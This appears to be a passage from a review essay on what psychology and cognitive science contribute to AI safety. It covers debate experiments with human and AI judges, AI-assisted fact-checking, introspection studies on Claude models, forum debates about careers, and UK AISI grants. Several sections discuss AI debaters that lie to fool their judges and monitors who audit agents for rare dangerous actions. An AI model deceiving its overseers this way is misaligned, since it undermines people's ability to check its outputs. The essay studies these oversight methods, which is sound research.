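The largest and most recent of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people on little-known facts about science and technology. Each person judged a single case, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The judges in the debates started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only modestly above it, so some may have come to doubt a false belief without learning to tell which debater was right.

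AI judges started out far more accurate than people, but debate didn't reliably improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The single adviser is also a weak baseline for debate. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, and it argues for the wrong answer half of the time, which few real assistants do. Carro and colleagues note in their review of earlier trials that when the debaters had no private information, judges did not consistently do better with debate than alone.

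It is harder to say what these experiments imply about AI far more capable than its judge. Experimenters have to test debate on questions whose answers they know, although it is meant for questions nobody can answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters' main advantage was having read the story, and, being human, they may not have found the most effective lies. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had not been trained to win. A success in the laboratory may therefore show only that the debaters were not good enough at lying. Failures are better evidence about more capable AI, because a judge whom a mediocre debater can fool has little chance against a much better one. Irving and Askell expected comparisons between forms of debate to be better evidence too, since one form might remain more reliable than another even if both became less accurate.

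### Pooling, discussion and help from AI

The UK government's AI Security Institute has drawn on Irving and Askell for its research questions. In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, the institute asks whether training improves when engineers give more weight to confident raters, pool several raters' answers, or let raters talk before they decide. It also calls for human trials of a newer form of debate that, in theory, can avoid some obfuscated arguments.

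Part of the case for pooling judgments is arithmetic. If three judges err independently and are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them will be right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 35% of the time, so a vote is more accurate than a single judge only when each judge is right more than half the time.

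Carro and colleagues tried all three ideas. Combining the judges' answers by majority vote gave an accuracy of 62.5% after the debate, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

The AI panels suggest that discussion can mislead judges who are too similar. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in 16.5% of the time when they were right and only 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave in 11.1% of the time when right and 27.8% when wrong. If people behave similarly, recruiting different kinds of raters would help an engineer more than scheduling more discussion.

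AISI also wants to know whether raters ignore an AI assistant's help or follow it blindly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Raters checked 1,918 sentences from AI answers for factual errors. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

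They then gave raters different kinds of help with the hard sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed the AI even when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and the passages it had quoted did better than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. With this kind of help, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. Once raters had more practice, the benefit disappeared, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate than having no help. An assistant that helps beginners in a test may therefore not still help them a few months later.

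### Language models as subjects

Language models are difficult for psychologists to study because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about inner life. A model that reports feeling uneasy may only be repeating how people talk. Sotala discussed this problem in a December 2025 essay. He had once believed that everything language models said about their experience was confabulated, meaning made up without any access to the truth. In 2022, Google's LaMDA had claimed to meditate and to have the same emotions as people, although it had nothing like the brain structures that people use to meditate. When researchers asked Claude Haiku how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one, but its internal activity showed that it had used a quite different method.

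An experiment by Anthropic did much to change his mind. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word a sentence about a crooked painting brought to mind, then edited the record so that the model appeared to have answered "bread". Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called the answer an accident. But if the researchers also inserted the model's internal pattern for "bread" before the answer, it sometimes said that the word had been intentional and gave a nonsensical reason for having thought of bread. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have been drawing on a trace of its earlier internal state.

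Sotala pointed out that people, too, can know what they want and invent the reason. In studies of moral dumbfounding, people keep condemning an act after giving up every argument against it. He also gave weight to cases in which a model's report matched what it did next. In one, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 talking to each other remarked that their conversation was getting stale, and then changed its style.

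Sotala now leans towards thinking that language models have "functional feelings", by which he means internal states that match the models' reports and play roles somewhat like those of the human feelings with the same names. He doesn't know whether language models have subjective experience, and often can't tell an accurate report from a confabulated one. Companies train models to deny being conscious, which may lead the models to deny that they can introspect at all. Telling a model that it can introspect might bring out a real ability or just encourage false reports. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with human subjects who guess what the experimenter hopes to hear.

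One way to avoid the problem is to change a model's internal state and observe its behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues shifted Claude's preferences by strengthening its internal patterns for "blissful" and "hostile". They suggest that models may naturally develop internal machinery resembling human emotions because companies train them to play a character with human traits. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, thought a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models, but considered it debatable whether people can learn about emotion in brains by studying the models.

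Human psychological words may still mislead. A researcher who looks for "hostile" inside a model will find the pattern that best fits the human word, even if the model's own states divide up differently. That pattern might also reflect only the presence of hostile language in the text. In *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, the researchers guarded against this by removing emotion words from the input and asking the model to express different emotions, so the wording of the input couldn't explain the differences in its internal activity.

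The best reply to the broader worry is to treat each human word as a prediction. If "hostile" correctly predicts how a model's choices will change when researchers strengthen the pattern, the word is useful for anticipating its behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. A neutral label such as "pattern 88" would have suggested no prediction to test. But each success supports only the part of the analogy that the researchers tested. Hostile people also bear grudges, for example, and researchers would need a different experiment to find out whether a hostile model does.

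## Whether psychologists should enter AI safety, and how

Sotala recommended that some people come to AI safety with a degree, or at least a minor, in psychology or cognitive science. Whether that was good advice depends on what such a degree teaches and whether anyone will fund the work.

### What readers made of the advice

Most comments on the EA Forum were favourable. One came from a doctoral student in psychology who was studying how people think about morality, partly to help define human values. The student pointed out that psychologists lacked good data even on whether ordinary people regard their own moral beliefs as objectively true. The answer could matter to anyone designing a value learner. Someone who thinks cruelty is objectively wrong and someone who thinks it is a matter of taste may make the same moral judgments but want different things from an AI that finds a flaw in their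 reasoning.

A psychology professor, commenting in August 2017, was surprised that AI safety had made so little use of 150 years of research on animal and human minds. The professor thought the field assumed a very powerful deep learning system with one general-purpose utility function, which engineers would have to match exactly to human morality. Animal minds had all evolved differently, with many specialised mechanisms and with emotions and motivations that coordinate them. Morality also consisted of separate and often conflicting mechanisms for favouring relatives, returning favours and enforcing norms. The professor saw no proof that a mind built on a very different plan would work.

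Language models have since weakened that last point, because they are general-purpose networks that can do a great deal without a set of evolved modules. The complaint about the utility function has held up better, since engineers shape a language model's behaviour through several kinds of training rather than writing a utility function for it.

Another reader asked why other people in the field gave psychology less weight. Sotala guessed that most of them had a background in mathematics or computer science and had never considered the problems from a psychological perspective. He also noted that some of his own work had received no response, possibly because he was so wrong about its usefulness that nobody bothered to tell him.

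Readers on LessWrong were more critical. One, who had moved from computer science through mathematics to psychology and philosophy, agreed that AI safety neglected psychology but suspected that it was right to. This critic argued that everyone has opinions about minds because everyone has one, and that many of these opinions are badly mistaken. The critic doubted that a psychology degree teaches people to think as precisely as AI safety requires, and thought mathematics does so more reliably. The critic advised anyone who wanted to combine psychology and mathematics to become expert in mathematics first.

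A cognitive science student later replied that the critic was wrong about the degree. More than 60% of the student's own programme was in mathematics, AI or computer science, though the student admitted to being behind people who studied only those subjects. One student's programme is weak evidence about a whole discipline, and psychology degrees usually contain much less mathematics. Still, it shows that one degree can combine technical training with cognitive science, which is close to what Sotala had recommended.

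The critic also worried that psychology might give false confidence to people without much mathematical training, who might like the idea that knowledge of human psychology can make an AI safe and use it to justify dangerous AI research. In 2017 the difficulty of building capable AI kept most of them out, but the critic expected machine learning to become easier to use. The critic had no example of anyone reasoning this way, and mathematicians can be overconfident too, for instance when they prove something about an idealised agent and apply it to a real system. Still, the critic thought that if AI safety turned out to be easier than expected, insights from psychology and philosophy would be a key reason.

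Another reader suggested that the replication crisis showed AI researchers had been right to ignore psychology. During the 2010s, psychologists repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the original results. Those failures are a good reason not to design an AI around textbook findings, but a weaker reason not to hire psychologists, who are more likely than computer scientists to know which findings failed to replicate. They also matter less for experiments like those on debate, where researchers directly measure how well the judges do, although small studies of that kind can fail to replicate too.

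### The exchange with 80,000 Hours

Sotala had singled out the 80,000 Hours syllabus, and Peter McIntyre of 80,000 Hours replied on 20 June 2017. He said the organisation had written the syllabus and a related career review for people interested in technical AI research, and that he had added a note to make this clear. He expected technical research to need a large share of the effort. 80,000 Hours had also advised many people on other routes, and its guide to AI policy recommended subjects such as political science, law and ethics.

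This didn't answer Sotala, who regarded value learning and world-models as technical problems. He asked whether McIntyre disagreed with that or found the case for psychology unpersuasive. McIntyre agreed that the problems were technical, but he thought that, all else being equal, most people would find it more useful to learn machine learning than cognitive science or psychology.

He made two exceptions. Personal fit could outweigh everything else, so he would be excited to see people from a variety of fields work on AI safety. The more people were already using one set of tools on a problem, the more reason there was to send others to learn different ones. Sotala agreed that machine learning seemed better if the question was which of the two subjects AI safety researchers should learn.

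To see how much McIntyre's point about crowding could matter, suppose the progress made by n people with the same training grows with √n, so each newcomer adds less than the one before. In an invented example, a field with 100 machine learning researchers gains √101 − √100, or about 0.05, from one more. If it has four psychologists, one more adds √5 − √4, or about 0.24. The psychologist is the better recruit if psychology is at least about a fifth as useful for the problem as machine learning. This assumes that psychologists can make progress by themselves. If they need machine learning researchers to turn their ideas into experiments, the advantage shrinks.

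Sotala's concession was therefore limited. His essay had asked for some people whose main background was the study of the mind, and that request is compatible with machine learning being the better choice for a typical newcomer. But he could no longer base general advice to students on it. Neither he nor McIntyre estimated how many psychologists would be enough, so they left open whether the field still had too few.

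### Who should set the questions

Linda Linsefors, a self-described "physics and math nerd", made a similar appeal on LessWrong in *Call for cognitive science in AI safety*, with three cosigners. Sotala commented that he had written about the same thing. Linsefors found her own values inconsistent and changeable, and thought that people should understand better what "values" and "want" mean before telling a powerful AI to work out their values and do what they want. She didn't know whether psychologists had already answered these questions. She also proposed studying friendliness in existing agents, including humans and organisations. Researchers could ask which mechanisms in the human brain make people care about others, and whether an AI could have something similar.

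Linsefors insisted that technical safety researchers should not set the agenda for psychologists. Ideas should flow both ways, and each field should be free to follow its own curiosity. One practical reason is that machine learning researchers will tend to ask psychologists for what they already know they lack, such as more reliable ratings, and may never ask why people care about one another. The drawback is that psychologists who follow their curiosity may produce nothing an engineer can use. Linsefors expected her proposal to have high value on average but very uncertain results.

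### A cognitive scientist looks for work

On 20 July 2022, Vael Gates published an EA Forum essay whose title begins "Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research". Gates had a doctorate in computational cognitive science, had run an experiment with thousands of participants, and had spent about five years looking for a way to contribute to AI safety.

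Many readers took the title of Irving and Askell's 2019 paper as an invitation to social scientists in general. Gates thought the paper described a much narrower job: working with machine learning researchers to run experiments on people. The job suited someone with roughly a doctorate in a quantitative branch of cognitive science or neuroscience who could program and already knew some machine learning. A master's student in economics who had never programmed would not qualify.

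When OpenAI published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it was hiring full-time social science researchers. By 2022 Irving had moved to DeepMind, which was filling one such post. One applicant told Gates that the early selection stages covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no questions about research on people. Gates guessed that zero to two such posts came up each year.

Gates encouraged social scientists to do technical or theoretical safety research if they could, but was less sure that the field should actively recruit them. The PIBBSS fellowship, a summer research programme, was trying to attract mathematically inclined people from other disciplines. Gates leaned towards recruiting directly from mathematics and theory, and would have found the fellowship's approach more convincing if more of the best safety researchers had come from social science.

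Gates was similarly doubtful about neuroscientists without a background in AI or computing, and one commenter had spoken to about a dozen who had become pessimistic about the relevance of their research. Gates's favourite counterexample was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers, which resembles the study of circuits in the brain.

Psychologists could also study the people who build and govern AI, for example through surveys or interviews like those Gates had conducted with AI researchers. Perhaps 5 to 20 people were doing excellent work of this kind, and Gates doubted there was room for many more. Policy and operations could take more people, though Gates accepted that moving into them often meant leaving one's academic specialty.

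Gates chose community building, which includes recruiting, teaching and mentoring people who may later do the research. The choice depended on personal preference as well as on which jobs were open. Experiments in which people stand in for AI systems sounded "not fun" to Gates, because they weren't really about understanding how humans work. Some of the psychologists best qualified for this work may not want to do it, which is a problem for anyone recruiting them. Gates's reaction also gives some support to Linsefors's view that psychologists should have a say in the research questions.

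TJ, who reviewed a draft of the essay, objected that Gates had confused job security with true demand, since AI safety might need 100 great social scientists even if nobody was funding them. Gates called this a favourite criticism and accepted that the essay was about the jobs available at the time. Another commenter, who claimed no expertise, thought the field could absorb 5,000 or more social scientists over 30 years if funding and interest grew as expected, counting those in universities, governments and companies, and including people who would explain research to policymakers or run support services.

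Other commenters knew of actual work. One had worked with sociologists while advising the UK government on AI safety and had found them extremely useful, but warned that such projects were hard to find without contacts. A psychologist who worked with the researcher Lucius Caviola was hiring for a laboratory that studied errors of judgment, including those that might lead to a fatal decision about AI. Sotala's essay had proposed such research under the heading of safety culture.

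Gates's estimate and the figure of 5,000 are hard to compare because Gates was counting vacancies for one specialised kind of experimenter, while the commenter was imagining every useful role for a social scientist over three decades. A graduate who has to earn a living should give more weight to the vacancies. The number of useful roles matters more to a funder, who can create vacancies, but the commenter estimated it from a list of possible tasks without working out how much each would reduce the danger.

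### Grants, posts and a workshop

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million whose research areas included cognitive science. Researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and companies could apply, and people only beginning to explore the subject were welcome, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing resources. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an assigned research sponsor. This help could be valuable to psychologists who don't yet know which experiments would be useful to AI engineers.

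Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University, is one of the fund's advisers. UK AISI quotes him on the value of cognitive science for designing aligned AI and for anticipating how AI will change human thinking. AISI wanted research on people who rate AI output and on people who audit AI agents for dangerous actions. Nearly everything these auditors see will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare dangerous action. Psychologists have studied the same difficulty in radar operators since the 1940s.

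The UK government announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They went to 60 projects in eight countries, and new partners had brought the fund to £27 million. The fund received more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so less than 7.5% succeeded. About 59% of the 101 shortlisted proposals succeeded.

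UK AISI listed cognitive science among the fields it had funded but didn't say how many projects were in that field. The three projects it described were a design for a safer AI system, an economic study of rules and incentives, and a method for making AI training more predictable. Psychologists could therefore compete for substantial grants, but it isn't clear that many won one. UK AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but has since said on the website of *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

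UK AISI also employs researchers directly. It advertised for a *Research Assistant*, with a deadline of 1 June 2026, to join a team that studies how AI systems influence people's attitudes and behaviour. The work included randomised trials on subjects such as persuasion and emotional relationships with chatbots. UK AISI welcomed psychologists and cognitive scientists and did not require a degree above a bachelor's. But applicants needed experience of experiments on people, strong coding skills, advanced statistics, and knowledge of how developers train and test the most capable models. The contract was for six months, at an annual rate of £65,000 to £75,000.

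For a *Research Engineer* studying AI's effects on society, the institute required enough knowledge of machine learning to understand recent papers, and listed cognitive science only as one of several desirable specialisms. Sotala had called basic proficiency in mathematics and computer science the minimum for anyone in AI safety. A psychologist with only that minimum would have struggled to get either job.

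A workshop planned for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting required less of newcomers. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues described it as "a call to arms" and intended it as an entry point for conference attendees, from developmental psychologists to anthropologists. They planned a half-day of six talks and discussion, ending with information about funding from UK AISI, where two of the five organisers worked. Participants were to help choose the research questions, which is closer to what Linsefors had wanted than a fund with preset priorities.

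One of the organisers' questions was what human ratings of AI output measure. Psychologists know, for example, that adding an irrelevant third option can change which of the other two people prefer. If this happens when raters compare an AI's answers, the AI learns partly from how engineers arranged the choices. Researchers had rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text.

Voudouris and colleagues wrote that cognitive science had so far played a limited role in how companies develop the most advanced AI. They were recruiting, so they had a reason to stress the neglect, but the two from UK AISI were also well placed to see it. Their complaint is much the same as Sotala's nine years earlier, even though their field has since gained grants and posts.

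They also noted that AI agents can now do software work that would take a person hours. This may weaken the argument for learning machine learning first, because a psychologist with a good idea for an experiment no longer has to write all the code. However, AI can also explain psychology to programmers, so it isn't obvious which kind of training has become more valuable. UK AISI still required strong coding skills in 2026. Psychologists who leave the programming to an AI also need some knowledge of how language models work to notice when the resulting experiment measures the wrong thing.
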